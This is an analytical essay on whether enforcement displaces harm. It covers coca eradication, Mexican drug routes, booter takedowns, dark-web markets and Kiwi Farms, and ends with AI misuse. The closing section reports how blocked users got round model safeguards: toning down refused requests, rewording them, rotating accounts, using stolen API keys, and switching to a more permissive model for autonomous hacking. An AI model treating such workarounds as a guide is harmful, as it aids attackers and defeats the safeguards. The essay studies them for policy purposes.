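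That seems about right, but it leaves open how much of Colombia's increase would have happened anyway. The two countries' figures also match less closely than they appear to. The United Nations estimated that Colombia had 163,300 hectares of coca in 2000, about 20% more than the American estimate. That difference equals a third of Peru's loss. Fields also became more productive in the late 1990s, so the same area could produce more cocaine.

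### Comparing whole countries

Statistical studies of the three countries find the same pattern over longer periods. *The Drug-Laden Balloon* (Rouse and Arce, 2006) examined US military aid and coca growing from 1980 to 2001. It found that coca growing fell in Bolivia and Peru and rose in Colombia, while the regional total did not change.

A companion study by Arce and Reales (2006), *Violencia política, asistencia militar de Estados Unidos y producción de coca*, added a direct test of the balloon effect. In 69 annual observations, a 1% fall in coca in two of the countries was followed a year later by a rise of about 1.05% in the third. They also found that US military aid was associated with less coca in general, but not where political violence was high. Colombia's armed groups, which protected coca growing and profited from it, could therefore explain part of the apparent displacement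 from Peru.

Raffo López and colleagues used data up to 2009 to estimate a separate equation for each country. When coca elsewhere in the region fell by 1%, it rose by 1.06% in Colombia, 0.84% in Bolivia and 1.33% in Peru. They conclude that the net effect of repression in any one country tends towards zero.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the percentages, because they apply to areas of different sizes. In 1990 Peru and Bolivia together had 171,600 hectares of coca and Colombia had 40,100. If the first two lost 1% (1,716 hectares) and Colombia gained 1.06% (425 hectares), the displacement rate was about 25%. By 2000 Colombia had most of the coca, and the same percentages implied about three new hectares for every one lost.

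For a cut in Colombia in 2000, the model implies much less displacement. If Colombia lost 10,000 hectares, Peru would gain about 3,250 and Bolivia about 600, a displacement rate of 39%. The real changes were close to this. Between 2000 and 2010, Colombia lost about 101,300 hectares, while Peru and Bolivia gained 34,100, or about 34% of Colombia's loss. The regional total fell by more than a quarter.

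That 34% may not all be displacement, either. Coca growers in Bolivia had protested against forced eradication. After Evo Morales, a former leader of their movement, became president, the government planned to maintain 20,000 hectares of coca. Bolivian farmers might well have planted more coca whatever Colombia did.

All of these country studies rely on about 20 years of data from three countries. With so little data, separate causes that raise coca growing in one country and lower it in another will look like a balloon effect. Dávalos and Morales (2022), in *Diffusion of crime control benefits*, object that the studies ignore where within each country coca grew and where the government attacked it. Citing Reuter among others, they note that the balloon effect has had little empirical testing for such a popular idea.

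### No balloon between neighbouring municipalities

Dávalos and Morales tested the idea across 1,116 municipalities within Colombia from 2001 to 2015. Their model relates the yearly change in each municipality's coca area to eradication there in the previous year, eradication in adjoining municipalities, and changes in coca in those municipalities. It also controls for permanent differences between municipalities and for anything that affected the whole country in a given year.

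Each additional hectare of coca sprayed from the air was associated with 0.09 hectares less new coca in the same municipality and 0.07 hectares less in neighbouring ones. If spraying had pushed coca next door, the neighbouring municipalities should have had more. Uprooting a hectare by hand was associated with 0.06 hectares less in the same municipality and no change in neighbouring ones.

Dávalos and Morales suggest that farmers noticed spraying nearby and feared they would be next. Growers interviewed for an earlier study said they knew spraying was under way because they could see the planes and helicopters at the airport. This would also explain why manual eradication had no such effect, since only people nearby can see a crew uprooting bushes.

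The exception was indigenous reserves, where the government first allowed spraying in 2007. Coca then increased in municipalities with reserves, and even more in their neighbours. Dávalos and Morales interpret this as displacement. But the model compares only the periods before and after the rule changed, so the increases could be due to something else that happened in those places after 2007. Displacement out of the reserves also doesn't easily explain why coca increased in the municipalities that contain them.

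The main result has weaknesses too. The authorities sprayed where there was a lot of coca, and an unusually large crop may shrink the following year even without spraying. An earlier study by Rincón-Ruiz and Kallis found more coca in neighboring municipalities a year after spraying. Dávalos and Morales reply that its method could not separate the effect of spraying in a municipality from that of spraying next door. Their own model does, but it depends on statistical adjustments because the spraying was not randomly assigned.

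### How the local and international results can both hold

Farmers learn about the risk of spraying mostly from what happens nearby. A farmer ten kilometres from the spraying sees the planes and responds by planting less coca. A farmer in Peru, or on the other side of Colombia, has no more reason than before to expect spraying, but may be offered a little more for coca and plant more of it. The same campaign can therefore cause both a diffusion of benefits nearby and displacement farther away.

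A municipal study would detect only the first. Dávalos and Morales estimate that spraying 100 hectares leaves 9 hectares less coca in the municipality and 7 less in its neighbours. If all 16 hectares reappeared, spread evenly over the rest of Colombia, each of about 1,100 municipalities would gain around 0.015 hectares (150 square metres). The model would also treat such an even rise as a nationwide change unrelated to spraying. If the 16 hectares reappeared in Peru, the data would not include them.

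The study is therefore good evidence against the idea that farmers simply move to the next valley, but it isn't evidence that spraying reduced the world's coca. The country studies cover the right area to address that question, but they can't rule out other causes. The two sets of results are compatible, but either could be wrong, and the rate of international displacement remains less certain than the local one.

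### Spraying that hardly reduces coca

A government can spray for years without reducing its country's coca much, and the reason may be that spraying has little effect on how much farmers grow rather than that the crop moves elsewhere. Mejía, Restrepo and Rozo (2017), in *On the Effects of Enforcement on Illegal Markets*, measured this effect using a diplomatic dispute. Ecuador complained that Colombian herbicide was harming its people and crops, and in 2006 Colombia promised not to spray within ten kilometres of the border. Colombia broke the promise at the end of that year, sprayed less there in 2007 than it had before, and stopped completely in 2008.

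The ten-kilometre line was unrelated to where coca grew well, so apart from spraying, land just inside it should have resembled land just outside. Mejía and colleagues used satellite data to compare one-kilometre squares on either side. Those outside the protected strip were about 10 percentage points more likely to be sprayed and had about 0.3 hectares less coca each. A second method, which tracked how the two areas changed after 2006, gave a difference of 0.22 hectares.

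Both methods imply that spraying one more hectare reduces coca by only 0.022 to 0.03 hectares. Even at the higher figure, the authorities must spray about 33 hectares every year to have one hectare less coca. Spraying costs the two governments a combined $2,400 per hectare, so this comes to $79,200 a year. Mejía and colleagues estimate that keeping one kilogram of cocaine off US streets by spraying costs the United States about $1.6 million, more than ten times what the kilogram would sell for.

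Colombia sprayed an average of 128,000 hectares a year between 2000 and 2008. If the border estimates held everywhere, this would have reduced coca by only about 2,800 to 3,800 hectares, even without displacement. Most of the crop would have kept growing where it was, though someone comparing the area sprayed with the small reduction in coca might conclude that it had moved. In the formula for net harm, D would be small and the displacement rate could be anything.

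If coca moved from the sprayed side to the protected side, the comparison would exaggerate the effect of spraying, just as a policing study exaggerates its effect when crime moves into the control area. Mejía and colleagues think some displacement is very likely, so they call 33 hectares a lower bound. But if farmers inside the strip also planted less because they saw planes nearby, as the municipal results suggest, the comparison would understate the benefit. The municipal estimates imply that the same amount of spraying reduced coca by about 20,000 hectares. The border study's design is more convincing, but it covers only one part of the country.

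### Diverted routes and violence in Mexico

Smugglers can move more easily than farmers because a new route needs no land or growing season. Researchers have difficulty knowing where to look for them. Dell solved this problem in Mexico by predicting where drugs would go and then checking whether they went there.

Melissa Dell's "Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War" studies mayoral elections from 2007 to 2010. The conservative National Action Party (PAN) was leading a national crackdown on drug trafficking, and its mayors tended to support it. The paper compares towns where PAN barely won with towns where it barely lost, because these should have been similar, while towns it won easily probably differed from others in many ways. After a narrow PAN victory, there were 27 to 33 more drug-related homicides a year per 100,000 inhabitants than after a narrow defeat.

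More than 85% of the drug-related violence consisted of traffickers killing one another. Dell's evidence suggests that crackdowns weakened the group in control of a town, and rivals then tried to take over the town. The crackdowns therefore directly increased this kind of harm, before any displacement.

Dell treated Mexico's roads as a network to find the displacement. In the simplest version of her model, traffickers take the shortest route from the places that produce drugs to the US border, avoiding towns where a PAN mayor has narrowly won. Suppose the shortest route goes through town A and is 500 kilometres long, and the next shortest goes through town B and is 530. If the PAN narrowly wins in A, the model predicts that drugs will start passing through B, even if B is far from A and its mayor hasn't changed.

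When a town acquired a predicted route, the value of drugs seized there rose by about 18%. Dell had not used changes in seizures to predict the routes, so this rise is good evidence that traffic moved. The chance of at least one drug-related homicide in a given month also rose, from 4.8% to 6.2%.

These spillovers were typically small compared with the violence in the towns that had the crackdowns. Dell's study is stronger evidence of displacement than any of the coca studies, but she does not estimate what share of the drugs moved, because this would require assumptions about production and seizure rates that she considers potentially untenable. The study also provides little evidence on how much reached American users, though she thinks a large and lasting fall in consumption is unlikely.

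Enforcement in one country can also cause violence in another. In *Scarcity without Leviathan*, Castillo, Mejía and Restrepo (2020) studied what happened in Mexico when Colombia seized more cocaine. Their 2014 working paper explains the mechanism. When demand is inelastic, a shortage raises the price by a larger percentage than it reduces sales, so the trade as a whole earns more. Traffickers can't ask a court to protect their share, and they have more to gain from fighting when there is more money to take.

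According to an account of the research from the Cato Institute, an American think tank, the supply of Colombian cocaine fell from 522 to 200 tons between 2006 and 2009, and the American street price rose from about $135 to $185 per pure gram. With a demand elasticity of −0.5, this price rise would cut consumption by about 15% but increase total spending by about 17%.

Violence in Mexico rose in months when Colombian seizures made cocaine scarcer, especially near the US border and in places with several cartels. Castillo and colleagues estimate that the fall in Colombian supply could account for 10% to 14% of the increase in Mexican violence between 2006 and 2009. The monthly timing makes this more persuasive than a comparison of two trends, but by this estimate most of the increase had other causes.

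Counting hectares or tons would miss this harm, because the seizures kept some cocaine from reaching users but led to killings instead. Castillo and Kronick (2020) argue in *The Logic of Violence in Drug War* that violence is a general risk of seizing drugs. In their model, killing cartel leaders also causes fighting, because bosses who don't expect to last have less reason to share profits peacefully.

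### Cultivation since 2014

In the 1990s the total area planted with coca was stable, which made the balloon metaphor seem apt. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) reports in *Illicit crop cultivation* that the area had reached a record 385,100 hectares by 2024, almost three times the level a decade earlier. Cocaine production rose even faster, to about 4,100 tons, more than four times the 2014 figure, according to UNODC's *Trends in coca cultivation and cocaine manufacture*. Growth in the planted area slowed from 35% in 2021 to 2% in 2024.

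Displacement alone can't produce growth like this. Colombia stopped aerial spraying in 2015 over health and environmental concerns, but spraying had so little effect in the border study that ending it could explain only a small part of the increase. *Peru bucks Andean trend of rising coca cultivation* (LatinNews, 2026) reported that in 2024 coca expanded in Colombia and Bolivia while Peru's declined for the third year running. That could be another shift between countries, or the three could have changed for separate reasons.

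Opium poppies, from which heroin is made, are a clearer exception to the balloon hypothesis. By 2025, after Afghanistan began enforcing a ban, the world's poppy area was 113,800 hectares, 63% below its 2022 level. After three years, farmers in other countries had not come close to replacing the lost crop. They may still replace it if high prices last, since poppies also grow in Myanmar and Mexico. Stocks of opium from earlier harvests could also have kept buyers supplied, which would reduce the price incentive for new growers.

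## What decides how much moves, tested on online crime

The share of harm that moves has ranged from about an eighth, in one estimate for suicide after British household gas became safe, to roughly all of it, for overdose deaths after the reformulation of OxyContin. Six conditions seem to explain much of this range. The first five increase displacement and the sixth reduces it:

1. Moving costs little. American power customers could get electricity from the next state over existing lines, whereas a steelworks is expensive to relocate.
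2. There is a close substitute. Heroin did for dependent users what oxycodone had done, but British homes contained nothing as convenient as toxic gas.
3. The motive is strong and lasts. Opioid dependence returns every day, while a fight outside a bar may never happen if a patrol interrupts it.
4. Unmet demand pays a replacement supplier. Cocaine users kept buying, so destroying coca in one place made it more profitable to plant elsewhere.
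5. The total is fixed. This produces the waterbed effect under the EU's emissions cap.
6. People are unsure how far the intervention reaches. Colombian farmers seem to have planted less coca when they saw planes spraying their neighbours' land.

The same person is more likely to carry on if moving is easy, a close substitute is available and the motive lasts. If demand remains unmet or the total is fixed, someone else can take over, so displacement can be complete even if everyone the police stop gives up for good.

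The conditions concern only the displacement rate, not relative severity. It is also unclear how much each condition matters when they conflict. In Medellín, for example, car thefts did not move even though the thieves presumably had a lasting motive.

### When a pattern carries over

A pattern measured in one setting also holds in another where its cause is present, but a percentage can't be carried over on its own. After OxyContin was reformulated, for example, knowing that people switch if they can get something similar would have been useful in any American state, but a displacement rate measured where heroin was plentiful would have been badly wrong where it was scarce.

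The mean forecast of 14% for carbon leakage can't be used to estimate the share of blocked users who will move to another AI model. But users may move for the same reason that carbon leakage occurs, which is that customers can sometimes get an equivalent product from a supplier outside the rules. Whether they can do this with AI depends on which other models are available and how good they are.

The rule also helps avoid analogies based on superficial resemblance. The area planted with coca in the Andes was stable for a decade, much as emissions are under a binding cap, but no law or physical limit kept it stable.

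### Why online crime is a good test

All six conditions come from offline cases, so online crime is a reasonably independent test of them. It is also a hard test, because offenders should be able to move with almost no effort when another website is a click away. *Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime* (Ife, Davies and colleagues, 2019) describes the internet as an environment that escapes the usual limits of space and time, but still proposes treating websites and services as places where crime can concentrate.

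Most of the other conditions also suggest high displacement. Illegal websites have many close competitors, and customers will pay whoever replaces a closed one. None of the markets below has a fixed total. Uncertainty is the main condition that helps the authorities, since customers can't easily tell which other sites the police are watching. On this reasoning, closing a website should reduce crime only briefly, if at all.

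### Attacks for hire

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites called booters sell these attacks, typically for $10 to $20 a month. Many targets are online gamers whose opponents want to knock them offline.

Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Booting the Booters*, studied police action against booters from June 2016 to April 2019. They counted attacks with decoy computers, which imitated the machines that booters use to amplify their traffic. A regression predicted each week's attacks from the long-term trend and the time of year. The researchers then looked for periods when the count was well below the prediction, and found five:

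| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration | Equivalent weeks without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
| Sentencing over the vDOS booter, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks | 0.7 |
| Police close the Webstresser booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
| Sentencing over the Mirai attack software, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks | 3.2 |
| FBI seizes 15 booter domains, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |

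The last column is the fall multiplied by its duration. A 30% fall for 13 weeks prevents about as many attacks as stopping all of them for 3.9 weeks, which is a modest benefit.

These estimates may somewhat overstate the effect of police action. The researchers identified the dips first and then matched them to events, and in a period with many arrests and court cases some matches could be coincidences. The dip after the Mirai sentencing also lasted until the week of the FBI operation, so attacks were already below trend when the FBI acted. This makes it hard to know how much of the later fall the seizures caused. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) studied the same operation using traffic data from a major internet exchange and two internet providers. It also found only a temporary reduction, and one booter soon returned under a new domain name.

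The longest effect followed a change that made booters harder to find. Until then, booters had advertised on HackForums, a large hacking forum, where customers could compare them. Another forum tried to fill the gap a few months later, but had attracted only about 800 members by the time it closed in 2018. Finding a booter that worked was apparently a large part of what made switching hard. Even customers who found one could be disappointed, because people leaving a closed service sometimes overwhelmed its smaller competitors.

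Payment was another obstacle. Collier and colleagues cite a study which found that after PayPal shut accounts linked to booters, only 11% of the vDOS customers who had paid through PayPal switched to bitcoin. Some of the others may have gone to a different booter, so 11% isn't a displacement rate, but it is low, given that switching to bitcoin takes a determined customer perhaps an hour.

Some attacks also moved in ways that a global count would hide. After Dutch police led the operation against Webstresser, attacks on targets in the Netherlands more than doubled for four weeks, probably in retaliation. After the FBI operation, the decoy computers recorded little growth in attacks, but the totals that booters published on their own websites started rising again in March 2019. The researchers attribute the difference to booters turning to networks of hijacked computers, which send traffic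 directly to the victim and which the decoys could not detect.

### The operation of 2022 and 2023

Police in several countries tried again on a much larger scale in December 2022. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first wave closed 48 booters, about half of those in operation. Twenty-five came back, half of them within 19 hours. In May 2023 a second wave closed 11 booters, nine of them for the second time, and all 11 returned within days. Operators usually chose a web address similar to the old one and announced it to customers on Telegram.

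The researchers used four sets of attack records: two from networks of decoy computers, one from a security company and one from the booters' own websites. After the first wave, attacks fell by 20–40% for about six weeks. The second wave had no statistically significant effect in any of the four datasets. The 20–40% figure may overstate the first wave's effect, since attacks often drop around Christmas. Two of the datasets also showed a significant drop the year before, when there was no takedown.

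The displacement rate in such a case depends on when one measures it. Suppose the closed booters had carried out 40% of all attacks. If the total falls by 30%, other services have replaced a quarter of the lost attacks. If the total is back to normal six weeks later, other services have replaced all of them. An evaluation that covered only the first month would show a reduction that did not last.

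It is less clear who drove the recovery. The booters that returned attracted 80–90% fewer visits than before, so most of their customers did not follow them to the new address. The two largest booters survived both waves but grew no faster than before. Vu and colleagues attribute the recovery mainly to small new services. It is also possible that most of the lost visitors had ordered few attacks, while a minority of heavy users found another supplier.

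Some customers knew of other sites. People visited the closed sites from about 653,000 internet addresses, and a quarter of those addresses were used to visit more than one of them. But an address doesn't necessarily correspond to one person, and someone who visited several closed sites didn't necessarily find an open one.

### Drug dealers and their reputations

A dealer on the dark web has more to lose by moving than a booter's customer does. Dark-web drug markets look much like eBay, but they hide participants' locations and take payment in bitcoin. Buyers don't know who the dealers are, so they rely on feedback from earlier customers. A dealer who starts again under a new name loses a reputation that may have taken years to build.

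In November 2014, police forces from Europe and the United States closed several online drug markets in Operation Onymous. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni (2017), in *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets?*, followed dealers on three large markets that closed and two that survived. Of the dealers who had sold only on the closed markets, 6% were selling on the surviving two after four weeks, and 8% after twelve.

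By contrast, 89% of dealers who had sold on both closed and surviving markets were still selling after twelve weeks. They already had accounts and customers elsewhere, which fits the idea that how hard it is to move matters. But they are probably also more committed than the average dealer, and they could keep selling without moving.

The 8% is a minimum, because the researchers traced dealers by name. A dealer who started again under an unrelated name would have looked like one dealer retiring and another arriving. However, fewer new dealers joined the surviving markets each week after the operation, so it is unlikely that large numbers reappeared there under new names in the first weeks. They could still have moved to smaller markets or sold drugs offline.

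Sales, estimated from customer feedback, fell for about nine weeks, even on the two markets that the police had not touched. This was a diffusion of benefits, as one would expect if dealers and buyers wondered which market the police would target next. In early 2015 sales recovered and soon far exceeded their previous level. The markets had been growing fast before the operation, so some of the new business would probably have come anyway. The data were also too patchy to test the change formally.

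*The recovery of online drug markets following law enforcement and other disruptions* tested this on 39 markets. The number of dealer names fell by 627 after the police raids of Operation Onymous, and by 910 after Evolution, by then the largest market, closed without a police operation. Evolution's size may explain the bigger fall. But dealers evidently disappeared in large numbers when the police had not just raided a market, so fear of arrest can't be the only reason. Losing the market where they had their reputation may be enough to make dealers disappear.

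In 2017 the police tried to exploit displacement. Dutch police secretly took control of an online market called Hansa. The FBI then closed a larger market, AlphaBay, without saying it was responsible. Many AlphaBay users moved to Hansa, where the police were collecting their messages and addresses. After running Hansa for 27 days, the police shut it down and announced what they had done.

van Wegberg and Verburgh (2018), in *Lost in the Dream?*, looked at the 220 dealers who joined the next large market, Dream Market, that July and August. About half had come from AlphaBay alone, 8% had used both markets and only 2% had come from Hansa alone. The other 40% had no traceable past. Of the 131 dealers with a known history, two-thirds had kept both their name and the cryptographic key that proved their identity to customers.

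The researchers suggest that Hansa's dealers were more afraid to move under their old names because they knew the police had been watching them. That may well be right, but the figures are weak evidence for it. Hansa was a far smaller market, and its dealers had two weeks less to move before the count ended, so fewer of them would have turned up on Dream Market anyway. Some of the 40% with no known history may have been Hansa dealers under new names, and others may have been beginners.

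A dealer who keeps the same name or key can carry a reputation to a new market. At the time, customers could look up either one on a search engine called Grams and see the dealer's sales and feedback on earlier markets, which should have made moving easier for dealers who didn't need to hide. Van Wegberg and Verburgh used Grams to trace the 220 dealers.

### Communities that lose their home

When a company closes an online community, the number of people who move and the harm each does can change in opposite directions. Kiwi Farms, a forum associated with harassment campaigns, is the best-documented case of a community with its own website. Some of the people its members harassed have killed themselves. In September 2022, after a public campaign, the internet company Cloudflare stopped protecting the forum from denial-of-service attacks, and several other companies withdrew their services.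 The forum went offline for about a week that month and another week in October.

Vu, Hutchings and Anderson (2023), in *No Easy Way Out*, compared activity before and after Cloudflare's decision. Kiwi Farms members moved quickly to the forum's Telegram channels, where they sometimes posted more messages in a day than they used to on the forum. Most went back as soon as the forum returned. Posts on its main rival, Lolcow Farm, did not increase significantly. By the end of the year, posts, active users and web traffic on Kiwi Farms were all about half their earlier level.

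The study also reports that 87% of casual users left, compared with about half of the core members, who had written 80% of the posts. These percentages exaggerate the effect of the disruption because they cover everyone who had posted since 2013, and many of those who "left" must have lost interest years earlier. The halving of daily activity is a better measure.

The disruption also attracted about 1,500 new members. For the first two weeks, their posts scored 2 to 2.5 times higher for toxicity on software that rates hostile language. This raises relative severity in the formula for net harm. But newcomers were only about 14% of the people who posted after the disruption. If they wrote 14% of the posts, each 2.5 times as toxic as usual, the average post would be about 20% more toxic. With half as many posts, total toxicity would still be about 40% lower than before.

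That calculation uses toxicity as a measure of harm, which is questionable for this kind of forum. A polite post that gives someone's home address could do more harm than many insults. The researchers had no data on harassment outside the forum, so they could not tell whether its victims were any safer.

Vu and colleagues also summarise studies of Reddit, which can close any of the communities it hosts. Chandrasekharan and colleagues (2017) found that bans can make the affected users less active and less toxic on Reddit itself. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) followed a community of Donald Trump's supporters that moved to its own website. Its members posted less there, but their posts were more toxic and radical. After Reddit banned a forum for "incels", men who resent their lack of sexual relationships, two independent forums appeared and grew rapidly.

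The average number of hostile posts per person can be higher on the new site even if no one has become more hostile. In a community where 80 people each write one hostile post a week and 20 people each write six, the total is 200 and the average is two. If only the second group moves, the new site's average is six, but its total is 120. Researchers have to compare the same users before and after the move to find out whether moving changes them. This matters for policy because a ban that only sorts people does less damage than one that radicalises them.

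Ownership helps explain why Kiwi Farms recovered as a forum. When Reddit closes a community, its members have to find one another elsewhere. The owner of Kiwi Farms had copies of everything, so he could reopen the forum with its old discussions as soon as he found a company willing to connect it to the internet. He eventually set up his own hosting company.

### Where the conditions failed

Moving online was technically easy, but people still had to find a service that worked, decide whether to trust it and rebuild a reputation. These obstacles make a low rate of migration among dark-web dealers unsurprising. This explanation risks being circular, because one can always find a hidden obstacle after people have failed to move. But it can be tested. If it is right, tools that carry reputations from one market to another should increase displacement. Grams, one such tool, closed in December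 2017, so fewer dealers should have moved after later market closures, other things being equal.

Kiwi Farms' members did not move to Lolcow Farm, although a forecaster judging by content would have considered it a close substitute because it dealt in similar material. Perhaps the members valued one another's company more than the subject. Another plausible explanation is that Lolcow Farm's users are mostly anonymous, so a well-known member of Kiwi Farms could not have kept his standing there.

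The conditions also barely cover newcomers, who may account for much of the recovery in these markets. From December 2017 to June 2018, British police paid for search adverts warning people who looked for booters that the attacks were illegal. Collier and colleagues found that attacks on British targets stopped growing during the campaign, while attacks on American targets grew faster. Growth in Britain resumed a few months after the adverts ended. The comparison covers only two countries, but it suggests that a steady supply of new customers was driving the growth, in which case a takedown can deter every existing customer and still have no lasting effect.

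Replacements appeared, as expected from the unmet demand, but the mechanism was somewhat different. Higher prices draw new growers into the coca trade, but Décary-Hétu and Giommoni found no rise in drug prices after Operation Onymous. Dealers could have raised their prices covertly by sending weaker drugs. But the surviving markets had plenty of stock, and adding another customer cost them almost nothing, so supply could recover without higher prices. This may be why online markets recovered in weeks, while coca took years to shift from Peru to Colombia.

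Uncertainty about how far the authorities could reach had the most disappointing record. It fits the nine-week fall in sales on drug markets the police had left alone. But in the booter operation, British police went further by setting up fake booters that warned anyone who registered. According to Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters*, a larger purpose of these sites was to make customers fear that the next booter they joined might belong to the police. After the police revealed the scheme in March 2023, forum users warned one another about it, and Vu and colleagues found that fewer people believed the attacks were legal or that the police would ignore them.

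Customers therefore had more reason to be suspicious in May 2023 than in December 2022, but the May takedowns had no measurable effect on attacks. The second wave was much smaller, and the most nervous operators and customers may already have left. Still, greater distrust did not lead to a lasting fall in attacks.

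## AI misuse: where blocked users go

Someone whose request an AI model refuses can try again within seconds, there or elsewhere. This is easier than what a dark-web dealer faces after a market closes, because the dealer has to win back customers. Judging by effort alone, displacement should therefore be high. The other conditions vary more from user to user, and they also work differently for the three main safeguards against misuse: refusals, monitoring and account bans.

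### What each safeguard does to the user

A refusal blocks a single request, and the user sees it immediately, so it is easy to learn by trial and error what a model will accept. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a fairly unskilled hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with help from two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The two models flagged a total of ten policy violations in more than 1,000 sessions. Each time, the hacker toned down the request and carried on, so he had no reason to look for another model. In the formula for net harm, the direct reduction was close to zero, so there was hardly any harm to displace.

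Sometimes a user who is refused keeps using the same AI system but attempts a different harm. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking propagandist in the Central African Republic who wanted Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the propagandist switched to a version that relied on anonymous sources. If the new version left out the names, its severity relative to the original was far below one.

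Monitoring covers a user's whole account, and the user can't see what it has detected. Similar uncertainty seems to have discouraged Colombian farmers from planting coca near sprayed fields. Users may also wonder whether developers share information with each other, which they sometimes do. But anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer knows that no developer is watching, so monitoring can't deter them from misusing it.

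A ban sets a user back more than a refusal does, though often not by much. A banned user has no public reputation to rebuild. Anthropic found that influence operations kept their standing instructions in text files and reused them across hundreds of sessions. With a little editing, those files would presumably work with another company's model. One man in Bangladesh who mass-produced fake news rotated through 29 Claude accounts.

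Other offenders avoid having an account at all. They steal API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model and charge the customer for it. One activist hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. If the developer disables such a key, the customer has to replace it and the thief moves on to the next one. Criminals now trade in this access, much as growers elsewhere replace lost coca when cocaine users keep buying. (Some buyers get less than they paid for. Anthropic found one group that sold cheap access to "Claude", passed the requests to a different model and stole the buyers' passwords.)

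Blocked users differ in how motivated they are. Someone who wants help with a cruel prank may lose interest before finding another model, while an employee of a state agency returns to the task the next day. No law or physical limit fixes the total amount of misuse, so there is no waterbed effect in the strict sense. But an agency ordered to run a particular campaign comes close to producing one, because it will probably finish the job with whatever tools it can get.

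### Two users who carried on

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who has since become prime minister. ChatGPT refused and the user dropped the subject. At the end of the month the user asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. The status report covered five of the six themes in the original request.

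OpenAI's investigators found matching posts online, but few people had viewed them. The YouTube videos each had fewer than ten views, and the most popular picture on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, had 108 views. The investigators probably found only part of the campaign, since the user reported that social media platforms had removed almost 200 of its accounts in the first few days.

The campaign might have failed just as badly with ChatGPT's help. The wider operation had hundreds of staff and ran Chinese open-weight models on its own computers, so it could easily do without ChatGPT's advice. Another case in OpenAI's report suggests that the quality of the text matters less than who posts it. A user linked to a Russian network generated seven posts with a single request. One got more than 150,000 views and another got 57, apparently because the first account had over 600,000 followers and the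 second had 827. The Takaichi campaign is a clear case of displacement, but the refusal may have prevented almost no harm even if the user had not turned elsewhere.

The other case is a Chinese-speaking hacker described in July 2026 by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules, and that it had disabled an account it believes was linked to the hacking. The hacker settled on DeepSeek, a Chinese model, and let it choose targets and attempt attacks largely unsupervised. Unit 42 thinks the controls on Western models probably led the hacker to pick the most permissive model.

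That is plausible, but there are other possible reasons. DeepSeek is very cheap, and the hacker also used it for a separate project that collected news of software flaws. The hacker may not have given up on OpenAI, either. Unit 42 found signs that the hacker had used Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, in developing attacks, but no chat logs survived to show what for. Unit 42's evidence doesn't support some press accounts that Claude had refused to take part in the attack. The hacker's Claude history had only ten entries, which were checks on the model, connection tests and one request to install software.

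The attacks that DeepSeek ran on its own did not fully compromise any target. Working by hand, the hacker stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 systems. So in the evidence Unit 42 recovered, the displaced activity caused less harm than the hacker's ordinary methods. Unit 42 thinks the DeepSeek attacks failed only narrowly, because the outcome depended on how the targets happened to be set up.

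DeepSeek's models are open-weight, but the hacker used them through the company's own online service, so DeepSeek could have monitored the account and closed it. The hacker had moved to a more permissive supplier, which may be an easier problem to solve than the use of a model that no company supervises.

### Why the cases don't yield a displacement rate

Both cases came to light through mistakes. The ChatGPT user went back to the company that had refused the plan and showed it the results. The hacker's AI agent accidentally put the hacker's working files on the open internet. When someone gives up after a refusal, there is no later misuse for a mistake like these to reveal.

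Suppose a developer blocks 1,000 people and investigators later find ten of them misusing other models. The displacement rate would be 2% if 20 people moved and investigators caught half of them, but 100% if all 1,000 moved and investigators caught 1%. The ten known cases fit both scenarios equally well.

Large collections of banned accounts have the same limit. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account for risk, based on who the user seemed to be, how much Claude had contributed and what harm resulted or could have resulted. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second.

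Users may have become more dangerous, as Guru and colleagues believe, though they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. Displacement could also produce this rise if safeguards mainly drove away less committed users. The data can't settle this because they cover only what people did on Claude before they were banned. A user who then gave up crime looks the same as one who moved to DeepSeek. The sample also includes only accounts with enough detail to classify, so it may not represent banned users in general.

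Anthropic acknowledges a similar blind spot for influence operations. It often sees an operation while the operators are still writing the material, but once the operation goes live, it has to rely on public sources and other companies. In one case, OpenAI passed on a tip about repeat offenders on OpenAI's service, and Anthropic's follow-up investigation uncovered a user who was mass-producing political tweets in Kenya. The case shows that companies can match offenders across services, but the Kenyan user may not have moved from ChatGPT to Claude, because people can use both at the same time.

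### How good the substitutes are

How much harm a blocked user can still do depends on the capabilities of the model they switch to. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, compared the cyber capabilities of open-weight and closed models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

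The four-month figure comes from 70 fairly short tasks. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on them as the best closed models from February. The seven-month figure comes from a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI considers the simulation weaker evidence because it has only a few such tests and the simulated networks have no active defenders. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the American government's testers at CAISI, similarly rates the model's cyber abilities as close to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February.

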